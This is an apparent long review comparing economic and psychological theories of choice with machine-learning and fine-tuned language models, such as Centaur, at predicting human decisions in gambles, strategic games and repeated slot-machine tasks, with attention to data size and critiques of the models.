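
Although this study is large, it doesn't test models with a lot of training data, as choices13k does, because the researchers fitted each model separately to each person. They used 90% of the person's choices to fit the model and predicted the other 10%. Each person made between 50 and 150 choices, so a model had roughly 45 to 135 to learn from. All 58 models were behavioural, and none was a general learning algorithm such as a neural network or a random forest.

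No theory was best for every type of gamble. For gambles with only gains, a model in which a deliberative and an emotional system jointly determine choice made the fewest wrong predictions, about 16%. For gambles that mixed gains and losses, two versions of cumulative prospect theory did best, with about 29% of predictions wrong. The best model also varied a good deal from person to person.

He and colleagues tried to use this variation by picking, for each person, the model that best fit their training choices. This predicted less accurately than using one good model for everyone. Fifty to 150 choices per person were apparently too few to identify the right theory, even with only 58 to choose from.

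Averaging the theories' predictions worked better. In one version, the researchers weighted each theory by how much it improved the group's predictions in training. This weighted average beat the best single theory for 72% of people on gains and 88% on mixed gambles, judged by the probabilities assigned to people's choices. Theories therefore contain partly different information about choice, and combining them can improve predictions without data from thousands of choice problems. An unweighted average did not beat the best theory on gains, because it gave poor theories as much weight as good ones.

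### Why the competition rankings differ

BEAST and its variants dominated CPC15, while prospect theory led this comparison on mixed gambles. Agassi and Plonsky identify four differences that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Pooled comparison | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Models admitted | Published models with a formula for the probability of each choice | Any program that returns a prediction |
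| Range of problems | Two outcomes at most, known probabilities, no feedback | Also many outcomes, hidden probabilities and feedback |
| Choice of test problems | Mostly by hand | At random |
| What a model predicts | Single choices by people it was fitted to | Choice rates in a new group of people |

The rule about formulas excluded BEAST, but it cannot explain prospect theory's lead. When Agassi and Plonsky included BEAST and the more flexible AdaBEAST, neither came first on the original test.

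The rule did affect what He and colleagues concluded about psychology. They found that the best models all transform both payoffs and probabilities, and took this as evidence that these transformations are essential for accurate prediction. A comparison can show that only if it includes good models without the transformations. AdaBEAST uses neither and still ranked near the top.

The choice of problems seems to have mattered more. BEAST's poor result on gains came largely from datasets by Stewart and colleagues, who designed their gambles to show that people's choices depend on which other gambles they see. In most of the gains datasets, each gamble paid a single amount or nothing. BEAST always gives expected value half the weight, which was apparently too much for these problems. When AdaBEAST's weights could vary, it used the unbiased sampling tool, which tracks expected value, 37% of the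 time on gains and 52% on mixed gambles.

Hand-picked problems can also make a simple rule look good. In one experiment in the collection, heuristics that had failed elsewhere predicted choices reasonably well. He et al. attribute this to problems such as whether to accept a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing, where a rule that treats all outcomes as equally likely gives the same answer as more complicated theories.

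That explanation may be incomplete, because Agassi and Plonsky later found that the problem labels in three datasets from the same article did not match the choices. This distorted the models' scores. Agassi and Plonsky removed these three datasets and a fourth in which people had faced many problems twice, so some test problems had also appeared in training.

The final difference is whether a model has data on the people it predicts. Prospect theory's parameters can capture one person's attitude to risk, while BEAST was designed to predict the behaviour of a population. Agassi and Plonsky tested the models on unfamiliar people by averaging each model's predictions for everyone else in the dataset. In that test, prospect theory's lead on mixed gambles was no longer significant, and AdaBEAST did not differ significantly from the best model on gains.

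Both tests used the same problems and choices, so a claim that a learned model has overtaken a theory may also hold for only one kind of prediction. The unfamiliar people came from the same experiment as the training data, as Agassi and Plonsky acknowledge, so this did not test transfer to another experiment.

### Problems on which theory is close to the ceiling

He and colleagues also asked how well the best theory available in each year since 1950 would have predicted the pooled choices. For gains, predictions improved little after subjective expected utility, a 1954 theory that replaces stated probabilities with subjective ones. Either later theorists made little progress, or little more could be predicted from payoffs and probabilities.

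Completeness can help distinguish between these possibilities. Prospect theory was 95% complete on the 50 Zurich lotteries that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, and a perfect model using the same inputs would have had only 2.7% less error. On choices13k, gradient boosting has had less than half the error of prospect theory.

When a theory's error is this close to the lowest possible with the current inputs, more data cannot give a learned model much of an advantage. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest looking for new inputs in such cases. Information about the person, for instance, could reduce the lowest possible error, since most of the remaining error comes from people valuing the same lottery differently.

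Prospect theory's ceiling depends on the set of problems. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* measures how well the theory predicts the whole distribution of people's answers to a lottery. The theory's completeness was 92% when it was fitted separately to gains and losses. It fell to 83% when one version had to cover both, so even a modestly wider task left more for another model to explain.

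Fudenberg, Gao and Liang report in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) that a three-parameter version of prospect theory was also 95% complete on 25 lotteries involving only gains. They point out that the theory might be flexible enough to imitate most ways of valuing such lotteries. This possibility weakens the score as evidence that people distort probabilities as the theory assumes. But a learned model still has little room to improve on the theory, because the remaining error is small whatever the reason for the theory's success.

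Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, tested this flexibility by giving each method noise-free examples from artificial valuation rules and measuring how well it recovered them. The methods included tabular foundation models, large networks pretrained on many synthetic datasets so that they can predict from a new table of data without further training. These networks imitated the artificial rules much better than a two-parameter version of prospect theory did. But on people's actual valuations of two-outcome lotteries, the two-parameter theory was nearly as complete as the networks.

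## Games and repeated choice

Learned models have also overtaken standard theories on decisions other than one-off gambles. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* lists bargaining outcomes and people's future jobs and wages among what machine learning can now predict better than classic economic models. Researchers have compared the two kinds of model most closely in games, where a payoff also depends on another person's choice, and in repeated choice, where people learn from the results of earlier choices.

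### Payoff matrices and level-k reasoning

A payoff matrix lists what two players get for every combination of their choices. The one below comes from a laboratory experiment, and Fudenberg and Liang (2017) discuss it in the working-paper version of *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*. Both players choose at the same time. Each cell gives the player's own payoff first and the opponent's second.

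| Player's choice | Opponent picks 1 | Opponent picks 2 | Opponent picks 3 | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 45, 45 | 50, 41 | 21, 40 | 81% |
| Option 2 | 41, 50 | 0, 0 | 40, 100 | 6% |
| Option 3 | 40, 21 | 100, 40 | 0, 0 | 13% |

According to level-k theory, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent and so picks option 3, which has the highest average payoff (46.7, compared with 38.7 for option 1). A level-2 player expects the opponent to pick option 3 and so picks option 2. Most people picked neither option 2 nor option 3.

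Classical game theory predicts a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player would gain by switching alone. Both players picking option 1 is an equilibrium here, but so are two other pairs. Many behavioural theories also include quantal response, the assumption that people pick better options more often but not always.

### A network trained on about 1,900 games

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such games, covering more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games. According to its 2024 preprint, a computer program generated 1,208 matrices with two options per player, and the researchers counted each matrix twice, once from each player's side. The 4,673 participants, recruited online, each played 20 games without learning the results. About 39 people faced each game.

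The researchers trained a neural network on 80% of the games, with only the eight payoffs as inputs, and tested it on another 10%. They fitted the theories to 90% of the games. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting how many people chose the first option. It also gives completeness, which here is 0% for random guessing and 100% for the network.

| Model | MSE | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
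| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 24% |
| Random guessing | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Level-1 with quantal response and risk aversion | 0.0218 | 82% |
| Best theory with fixed parameters | 0.0181 | 86.5% |
| Best theory with parameters set by networks | 0.0096 | 97% |
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 100% |

Nash equilibrium scored 24% only because the researchers measured how much of the variation in choices it explained. By squared error, it did worse than guessing.

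The completeness scores are calculated as if the network were perfect, but it is not. The error from random guessing implies that a single choice has a variance of about 0.25 − 0.0875 = 0.1625, so with 39 people per game, sampling noise alone contributes an error of roughly 0.0043. Subtracting this leaves an error of 0.0030 for the network and 0.0138 for the best theory with fixed parameters. The network also outperformed the best theory with fixed parameters in a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, where its error was again 0.0073, compared with 0.0160 for the theory.

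Zhu and colleagues trained their models at only one dataset size, about 1,900 training games. An unaided network predicted choices better than the psychological theories at that size, so the crossover point must be lower, but how much lower is unknown without a learning curve.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers built a hybrid model around quantal response, which has the same form as the smooth choice rule for gambles. The probability of choosing option A depends on η times its advantage in expected utility, given what the player expects the opponent to do. A higher η means less noisy choices. Standard theories use one η for every game, but the hybrid uses a neural network to set η from each game's payoffs. If option A is worth 10 units more than option B, the model predicts that 88% of people will choose A when η is 0.2, but only 62% when η is 0.05.

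Letting η vary in this way lowered the error of a level-2 theory from 0.0182 to 0.0125, and letting the player's beliefs about the opponent's noise vary as well lowered it to 0.0109. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of a game affects how well people act on their beliefs more than it affects how well they predict their opponents.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. When only the beliefs about the opponent varied, the error rose to 0.0291. A model with variable beliefs can reproduce one with fixed beliefs, so the increase must come from overfitting or poor training, and the comparison provides little evidence about people.

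Choices were noisier in games with variable or unequal payoffs and in games that take more steps of reasoning to solve. They were less noisy when one equilibrium was best for both players. An index built from such features explained a third of the variation in the network's η. In the second experiment, people took longer and felt less certain of their choices in games that scored high on the index, but both correlations were below 0.25.

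### Earlier results with a few hundred games

Learned models had already done well on much smaller collections of games. *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) combined data from nine experiments to compare a neural network with the best existing theory, in which players respond noisily to a mixture of less sophisticated players. The theory also used expert-designed features to describe the least sophisticated players. The network predicted significantly better than the theory without using those features, and its lead was considerably larger than the improvement the features had brought to the theory. The nine experiments probably contained no more than 142 games, which is the total for ten experiments used in similar comparisons.

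A later test was less favourable. In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks of the same design on 80% of 366 games from 12 experiments. The scores depended so much on which games were in the test set that the researchers repeated the procedure 250 times. Without an explicit step for reasoning about the opponent, the network only matched a theory with five parameters. Adding that step improved its predictions substantially.

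In the published version of *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (2019), Fudenberg and Liang used an ensemble of decision trees to predict the most common choice in games with three options per player. The table shows the share of games each model predicted correctly.

| Games | Number | Level-1 | Level-1 with risk aversion | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From laboratory experiments | 86 | 72% | 79% | 77% |
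| With random payoffs | 200 | 87% | 92% | 86% |
| Designed by an algorithm | 200 | 36% | 41% | 73% |
| All | 486 | 63% | 68% | 74% |

The researchers developed the theory with risk aversion by studying 14 laboratory games in which the trees predicted correctly and level-1 did not. They noticed that people in these games preferred options with a slightly lower average payoff but less variation, so they raised each payoff to a power of about 0.6 before averaging. In the game shown earlier, this moves option 1, which most people chose, ahead of option 3. The adjusted theory did about as well as the trees on the laboratory games, which the researchers had used to develop it, and better than the trees on the random games, which were new.

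A hybrid model made the best predictions overall. For each game, it used simple decision trees to choose between the risk-averse level-1 theory and a rule that picks the equilibrium best for both players. Fudenberg and Liang report in the working paper that the hybrid was right in 79% of all the games.

### Why learned models caught up so early

Part of the explanation is that these learned models already contained a good deal of theory. The decision trees' inputs indicated whether each option was the level-1 choice, whether it belonged to an equilibrium and whether it had the best worst case, so a single split could reproduce a theory's prediction without the tree having to work from raw payoffs. Plonsky and colleagues had similarly found that theory-based inputs let a random forest match BEAST after training on only 90 gambles.

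Hartford and colleagues instead built knowledge about games into the network's structure. They assumed that the order of the options in a matrix does not matter, so the network applies the same weights to every cell. For a game with three options per player, this cuts the number of weights by a factor of nine. The network also compares each payoff with the highest in its row and column. Ordinary networks often overfitted these data, but did much better when the researchers shuffled the rows and columns during training. Even the specialised network began to overfit when they added a third hidden layer.

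The experiments with ElementaryNet show that strategic reasoning is the kind of structure that matters. D'Eon and colleagues designed this network so that it could not work out what an opponent would do and then respond to it. On its own, it predicted less accurately than a theory with two parameters, but with one added step of strategic reasoning, it did as well as the 2016 design with the same kind of step.

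The choice of games affected the results at least as much as the choice of model. Fudenberg and Liang used two sets of 200 games. The theory predicted better on the random games, where it was right 92% of the time and left little room for the trees to improve. The trees predicted better on the second set, which the researchers had designed to contain games in which few people would make the risk-averse level-1 choice. That design made the theory's bias large, which makes an early crossover likely.

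Like the 2025 study, most of these studies used only one dataset size, but a tie at one size locates the crossover more precisely than a win does. The network that D'Eon and colleagues trained without a strategic step matched the five-parameter theory at about 290 training games, so the crossover for that pair was probably near that size. On choices13k, a network needed roughly 400 problems to match prospect theory. On this evidence, unaided networks may not have reached the crossover with much less data in games than in gambles.

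### Repeated choice in the Horizon Task

In the Horizon Task, people choose between two slot machines with unknown average payoffs. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and then people make either one or six free choices. Exploring the less familiar machine is more useful with six free choices, because people can use what they learn. Their first free choice is also more erratic when they have six, which psychologists call random exploration.

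The standard model is a logistic formula with three parameters:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ΔR + αΔI + B)/η])

Here ΔR is the difference in the average rewards seen so far, ΔI marks which machine people know less about, and B is a preference for one side. A higher η means more noise, and the fitted η is higher when people have six choices. But this noise includes everything the formula can't explain, including any regular habits it leaves out.

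In November 2026, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, tested whether neural networks could find such habits in 169,376 games played by 1,392 people. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − L_model / L_null

L is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person made. The null model always predicts the overall choice rate. A score of 0 means the model predicted no better than the null model, and a score of 1 means it gave every actual choice a probability of 1.

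The standard model scored 0.22 and the networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39. The standard model assigned people's actual choices an average probability of 58% (geometric mean), and the best network assigned them 65%.

The networks in this comparison were also given the identity of the person choosing. Without that information, they predicted 81.1% of choices correctly when people had one free choice and 73.1% when they had six. The standard model, with one set of parameters for everyone, scored 80.7% and 73.2%. Training on about 135,000 games thus gave the networks almost no advantage over the standard model in predicting the choices of an unidentified person.

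Some of the gain in pseudo-R² may also come from how the researchers fitted the standard model. They fitted it to each person separately, using about 50 games per condition, and these individual fits were hardly more accurate than the pooled one. A network learns from everyone at once and can adjust for each person. A version of the standard model that also shared information across people might make up part of the difference.

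The networks did not improve most on the erratic choices, which they should have done if random exploration consisted of habits that the formula had missed. People remained about 6 percentage points less predictable with six free choices ahead than with one, both for networks that had information about the person and for standard models fitted to each individual. Giving the networks information from earlier games did not remove the gap, although that information covered only the dictated plays.

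This rules out one explanation for random exploration, that the standard formula was too simple to capture regular behaviour in these data. It does not show that the choices are truly random, because Luo and colleagues acknowledge that eye movements, fidgeting or boredom, which the data don't include, might make them predictable.

The study also compared the models on a smaller dataset containing only each person's first game, which left about 1,100 games for training. The standard model predicted 88.1% of choices correctly in the short condition and 76.7% in the long one, compared with 82.8% and 75.3% for the networks. With 135,000 games, the two approaches tied. This fits the expected pattern, in which a simple model's advantage shrinks as the data grows. But the smaller dataset had only about 140 games for testing, so chance could explain the standard model's lead there.

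### Accurate predictions that depend on the wrong information

A network that predicts repeated choices well may not use the same information as the people making them. Xie tested this in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (September 2026) with simulated people whose decision rules were known exactly. In one task, they chose 200 times among four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted. Xie trained two kinds of neural network on these choices and fine-tuned the language model LLaMA, much as other researchers had trained Centaur, a language model of human choices.

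In one condition, the simulated people relied only on the rewards they had received. The true decision rule gave their choices an average probability of 70%, and LLaMA gave them 68%. Xie then replaced each person's past rewards with someone else's and left the past choices unchanged. The probability of the original choices fell to 9% under the true rule but only to 56% under LLaMA, and the predictions of one of the other networks changed even less.

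LLaMA could predict well without relying much on rewards because past choices carry much of the same information. A person who keeps returning to one machine has probably been winning on it. Even when Xie trained LLaMA without any rewards, it gave the person's actual choice an average probability of 62%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The replaced histories combined one person's choices with another's rewards, an unnatural pairing that no model had trained on. But researchers do remove or replace inputs in this way to infer what people pay attention to. Someone who applied the method to LLaMA here would conclude that rewards mattered little, even though only rewards mattered. Theories are not automatically more reliable, since the models ranked differently on how faithfully they responded in a second task, where simulated people searched a grid for rewards.

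A learned model can therefore be more accurate than a theory and still be worse at predicting what would happen if the rewards changed. Similarly, the higher pseudo-R² of the Horizon Task networks does not show how people decide.

### Varying the number of people and trials

*How much data is needed for predictive models of consumer choice?* (Varghese, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of people and the number of choices per person, using data from 302 people who each made up to 42 product choices. A random forest predicted more than 80% of choices correctly after training on about 50 people with fewer than 20 choices each, or under 1,000 choices in total. A neural network needed slightly more data.

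Accuracy levelled off at moderate sample sizes, which Varghese and colleagues take to mean that people's choices are predictable only up to a point. The plateau may equally reflect limits in the two methods or in the product information they had. The researchers also derived a simple decision tree as a cognitive model of the choices, but their conference abstract doesn't report its accuracy. The study therefore shows how quickly two learned models approach their best performance, but not whether a theory would have predicted better with fewer people or trials.

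## Language models trained on human choices

The networks that Bourgin and colleagues trained on choices13k started from random weights or from BEAST's simulated choices, so it is clear how many choice problems they had learned from. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including accounts of risks, bargains and regrets, before psychologists tune them on choices. A language model tuned on 900 problems may therefore behave like a network trained on thousands, so comparing it with a theory at 900 problems no longer shows how much data the model needed.

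### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on written records of experiments. If 70% of people press the J key at a given point in an experiment, the fine-tuned model should give J a probability of about 0.7 at that point.

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. Many researchers instead freeze the original weights and train small additions called low-rank adapters. If a layer turns an input X into XW, the adapted layer computes

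Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where only L₁ and L₂ change during tuning and α sets how strongly they count. With h inputs and o outputs, W has h × o weights, while L₁ has h × r and L₂ has r × o. The number r is the adapter's rank. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W has 64 million weights and an adapter of rank 8 has 128,000. A higher rank lets tuning change the model more.

### Lotteries described in words

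Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied 1,000 choice problems in which a language model had described randomly drawn lotteries in words, without stating payoffs or probabilities. In one problem, the options were a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. Participants read only that the first option was consistent but offered no surprisingly high reward, and that the second suited people who like the excitement of a larger possible gain. The gamble always pays more than the sure option, but someone who read only these descriptions could reasonably choose the sure option.

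On average, 31 people chose once in each problem, without feedback. The researchers used 900 problems for training and tuning, and 100 for testing.

| Method | MSE | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, also tuned on numerical gambles | 0.0110 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0121 | 87% |
| GPT-4o, also tuned on BEAST's simulated choices | 0.0123 | 85% |
| Small neural network using text embeddings | 0.0138 | 89% |
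| DeBERTa | 0.0162 | 92% |
| RoBERTa | 0.0169 | 87% |
| Language model without fine-tuning | 0.0170 | 87% |
| The same with BEAST-based personalities | 0.0220 | 81% |
| BERT | 0.0260 | 84% |
| Boosted trees using BEAST-based features | 0.0395 | 73% |

BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are older language models, much smaller than GPT-4o. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the meaning of a text.

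The table includes three ways of adding BEAST. The features came from a language model, which identified the option each of BEAST's tendencies would favour, such as which one had the better worst case. The personalities were prompts for a language model to answer as, for example, someone sensitive to the difference between gains and losses. The simulated choices were BEAST's predictions for 20,000 numerical gambles, which the researchers used to tune GPT-4o. None of the three improved on the same approach without BEAST, and the features did worst of all.

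### Why BEAST did not help

The error of 0.0395 may mostly reflect information lost when the features were extracted. BEAST calculates with payoffs and probabilities, which these problems leave out. The extracted features recorded only which option a tendency favoured, so a tiny advantage looked the same as a huge one. The trees also lacked BEAST's predicted choice rate and the text itself, whereas BEAST-GB, the hybrid that does well on numerical gambles, uses both a prediction from BEAST and the full description of the problem. Marantz and Plonsky suggest that people may process words and numbers differently, and that BEAST's concepts may not suit ambiguous text, but their results don't require either explanation.

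A fairer test compares GPT-4o with and without BEAST's simulated choices, because the model and the human data are the same in both cases. The error was 0.0123 with the simulated choices and 0.0121 without them. That difference is far too small to interpret with 100 test problems, so the comparison gives no evidence that BEAST helped or hurt.

Pretraining explains more of the pattern. The language model without fine-tuning had about the same error as RoBERTa after tuning on 900 problems, even though the researchers had used human choices only to recalibrate the untuned model's answers. RoBERTa did much better than BERT, which has a very similar design but was pretrained on far less text.

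In another test, this time on numerical gambles, Marantz and Plonsky trained GPT-4o and the hybrid model BEAST-GB on 935 of the 1,039 problems in choices13k that had neither feedback nor hidden probabilities. On the other 104, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0094 (0.0092 in the article's text) and GPT-4o had an error of 0.0104. BEAST-GB did better, as expected with fewer than 1,000 training problems, but only by about one standard error, using the formula given earlier for comparing two models.

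The near-tie matters more than the ranking. On Bourgin and colleagues' learning curve, a network that started from random weights would have an error of about 0.015 after 935 problems and would need roughly 4,500 to reach 0.0104. Pretraining on text may therefore have replaced several thousand choice problems as training data. This estimate is rough because the curve also covers problems with feedback. The choice rates themselves might also have been in GPT-4o's training data, because choices13k was public before OpenAI trained the model. This is less likely for the worded problems, which the researchers had not yet published.

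Adding the 935 numerical problems to GPT-4o's training lowered its error on worded lotteries from 0.0121 to 0.0110. If that improvement is real, people's choices in the two formats have something in common, which is evidence that they don't differ fundamentally.

### Centaur

Binz and Schulz found in *Turning large language models into cognitive models* that tuned language models could beat traditional cognitive models in two areas of decision-making. In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues extended the idea to 160 experiments in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and used it to tune Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, into a model they named Centaur.

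Each record in Psych-101 describes one person's whole session in plain English, including the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next. The experiments include gambles, slot machines, memory and category learning. Tuning penalized only errors in predicting the person's responses. The adapters had rank 8 and added 0.15% to the number of weights. Tuning made one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting.

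They tested Centaur on the 10% of participants in each experiment whom they had held out from training, and then on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 means the model gave people's responses an average probability of 64% (geometric mean), and 0.56 corresponds to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without tuning | Cognitive model |
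|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had such a model. The result with three slot machines is less impressive than it looks, because Centaur's training data, Psych-101, includes tasks with two machines and with more than three, while the cognitive model had to use parameters fitted to a task with two. The cognitive model did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

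The comparison on new people also gave Centaur an advantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur could use all of a person's earlier choices in the session, so it could adjust its predictions to someone who kept avoiding risk, which prospect theory with shared parameters cannot do. Part of Centaur's lead may therefore come from using those earlier choices.

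### Centaur's predictions for gambles

The risky-choice data in Psych-101 include CPC18 and choices13k. Centaur's leads over the cognitive model on these two were the seventh and tenth largest among the 32 types of task compared.

But the test held out people rather than problems. About 16 people answered each problem in choices13k, so the training data usually included roughly 14 other people's answers to the same problem. The result therefore doesn't show how well Centaur predicts choices between new gambles.

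Binz and colleagues also estimated how well any model could predict the choices in choices13k from the problem alone. Centaur did substantially better than this limit because it also used the rest of the session. When it had to predict each choice without the person's other choices, it only matched the cognitive model, and both got about halfway to the limit.

So Centaur's whole advantage over the theory on choices13k came from context. This test may be a little unfair to Centaur, because it had learned from complete sessions, not isolated choices. Still, the theory appears to have been a form of prospect theory, and both boosted trees and the mixture of theories easily beat prospect theory on the same dataset. There is no evidence that Centaur predicts a population's response to a new gamble better than models trained only on gambles.

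### Does Centaur exploit shortcuts?

Several critics argue that Centaur predicts well for the wrong reasons. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's past choices. Someone who has pressed J five times will often press it again, and a model can learn this without using any information about the task.

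In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions in one version, replaced them in another with an order to always answer J regardless of the other text, and in a third deleted everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading ones, and on two tasks with only the sequence of keys. It always did best with the original text, so it used some of the information that the altered versions lacked. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

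The evidence for that conclusion varies in strength. Removing the instructions left the description of every trial in place. In one task, the descriptions include what each tree looked like and how many points the person got for planting it, so a reader could work out most of the rules from them. The misleading instruction is a weak test because Centaur is meant to predict what people do, whether or not they follow instructions. The record shows participants pressing both keys, so a good model should not predict that they will follow the instruction.

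The result with only key presses is harder to dismiss, and it also calls the comparison with cognitive models into question. If a sequence of key presses is enough to beat a cognitive model, beating that model shows little about how well Centaur captures people's reasoning.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur has not undergone severe tests. They also point out that it has none of the basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Musslick and co-authors (2025) argue that a model may predict each choice from a person's real past choices and still behave unlike a person when it has to produce a whole sequence by itself. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on producing whole sequences in three tasks. In one of them, the Horizon Task, Centaur's own choices earned an average reward of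 54.1, close to people's 52.8.

Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute argues in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks are too few to refute the broader programme, but enough to shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science before publication. Other researchers have written the most detailed reply so far.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tuned smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed information from the text in stages. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

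R = (ln k − L_altered) / (ln k − L_original)

Here k is the number of possible responses, ln k is the score from guessing, and L is the model's negative log-likelihood. R is 1 when L is 0, and R is 0 when the model does no better than guessing. The table gives averages for eight models on 27 experiments.

| Text given to the model | R |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
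| With vague words in place of what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

The third version keeps the layout of each trial but replaces details with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape". This eliminated the models' advantage, although it should have had little effect if they relied only on past choices and the layout. The small loss without instructions agrees with what Liu and Ding found. Oh and Gobet also confirm that past choices help a great deal in predicting behavior in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but those tasks were not typical.

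This is good evidence that the tuned models use the content of an experiment, but weaker evidence about how much they need it. A model that had only lost information should guess, which would give an R of 0. The negative values mean that the models gave high probabilities to choices people didn't make, probably because they had never been trained on such vague text. To find out how much past choices can predict, researchers would have to tune a model on past choices alone. Such a model might do better than −0.26, since a language model in Xie's simulations predicted quite well after training without any rewards.

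Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. The models' predictions changed in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer, but hardly changed in one where people pick the odd one out of three objects and order carries no information.

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine experiments in which people answered questions about computer code, a kind of task absent from Psych-101. Centaur's predictions were closer to people's answers than the untuned Llama's. Centaur also depended less on earlier responses and gained more from information about the task.

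The critics and the defenders have mostly tested different experiments. On choices13k, the test with isolated choices supports the critics.

### What happens with more data or larger models

Other studies have measured how predictions improve with scale, but they did not all scale the same thing. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, mainly varied the computing power used for pretraining. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, varied the number of people whose answers they used for tuning. Oh and Gobet varied both the number of people and model size.

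| Study | What varied | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and Gobet | Model size | 135 million to 14 billion weights |
| Oh and Gobet | People per experiment | One-sixteenth to all of Psych-101 |
| Ziems and colleagues | Pretraining compute | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations |
| Ziems and colleagues | Size of tuned models | 0.5 to 8 billion weights |
| Kolluri and colleagues | People per study | 1% to 50% of participants |

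Model size made very little difference for new people in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet rebuilt Centaur and got a score of 0.524. A model with 0.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as Centaur, matched that score if its adapters had a rank of at least 32. At rank 8, which Centaur used, a model needed about 3 billion weights to match it. The rebuilt Centaur also stored its original weights at lower precision, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model is as good as a large one tuned in the same way. But with adapters of equal rank, going from 0.6 to 14 billion weights improved the score by only 0.019, while tuning the smallest of these models improved it by 0.203.

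Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. Eight tuned models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments but between 0.788 and 1.033 on these, and larger models did better. Only three of the 14 tuned models beat an untuned model with 14 billion weights, so tuning on 10 million human choices was a poor substitute for a larger pretrained model when the experiment was new.

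Ziems and colleagues compared 85 models that differed in pretraining compute but not in design or source of text. Average prediction error on Psych-101 fell steadily as compute rose. They then used 35 public models to estimate the effect on accuracy. For one slot-machine task, they expect about 40 times as much compute to raise accuracy from 72% to 90%, though people may be too inconsistent for any model to reach 90%.

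The researchers do not expect more compute alone to help much on at least a third of the tasks. CPC18 is one of these, and choices13k also showed a weak link between prediction error and accuracy. They suggest that people's attitudes to risk vary too much, even from one session to the next. Another possibility is that accuracy is a poor measure for gambles, since even expected value identifies most majority choices.

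Ziems and colleagues also tuned models of different sizes on Psych-101. On CPC18, the largest models were not significantly better than the smallest. Size still helped on two other tasks, which were chosen because larger models had done better on them before. The CPC18 result fits the finding that model size matters little once a model has learned from other people in the same experiment.

Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments and doubled the number of people four times. Their largest model improved by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 with successive doublings. On average, each gain was about four-fifths of the one before. If that continued, the next doubling would add about 0.006, and all further doublings together would add about 0.03.

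Kolluri and colleagues found an earlier plateau in a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments. They tuned models on 170 of the studies, using between 1% and 50% of the participants, and tested them on other people in the same studies and on the remaining 40 studies. In both tests, the gains levelled off at about 10% of participants, or roughly 190 people per study on average. By then, accuracy on new people in the 170 studies had risen from 71% to 75%. The researchers suspect that larger models would keep improving beyond 10%.

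The training methods that improved accuracy for individuals differed from those that improved the spread of predicted answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data from the 170 studies brought a 14-billion-weight model's predicted distributions 26% closer to people's in the 40 new studies, but its accuracy for individuals fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model that always predicts a typical answer can be close to most individuals' answers while missing how much those answers differ.

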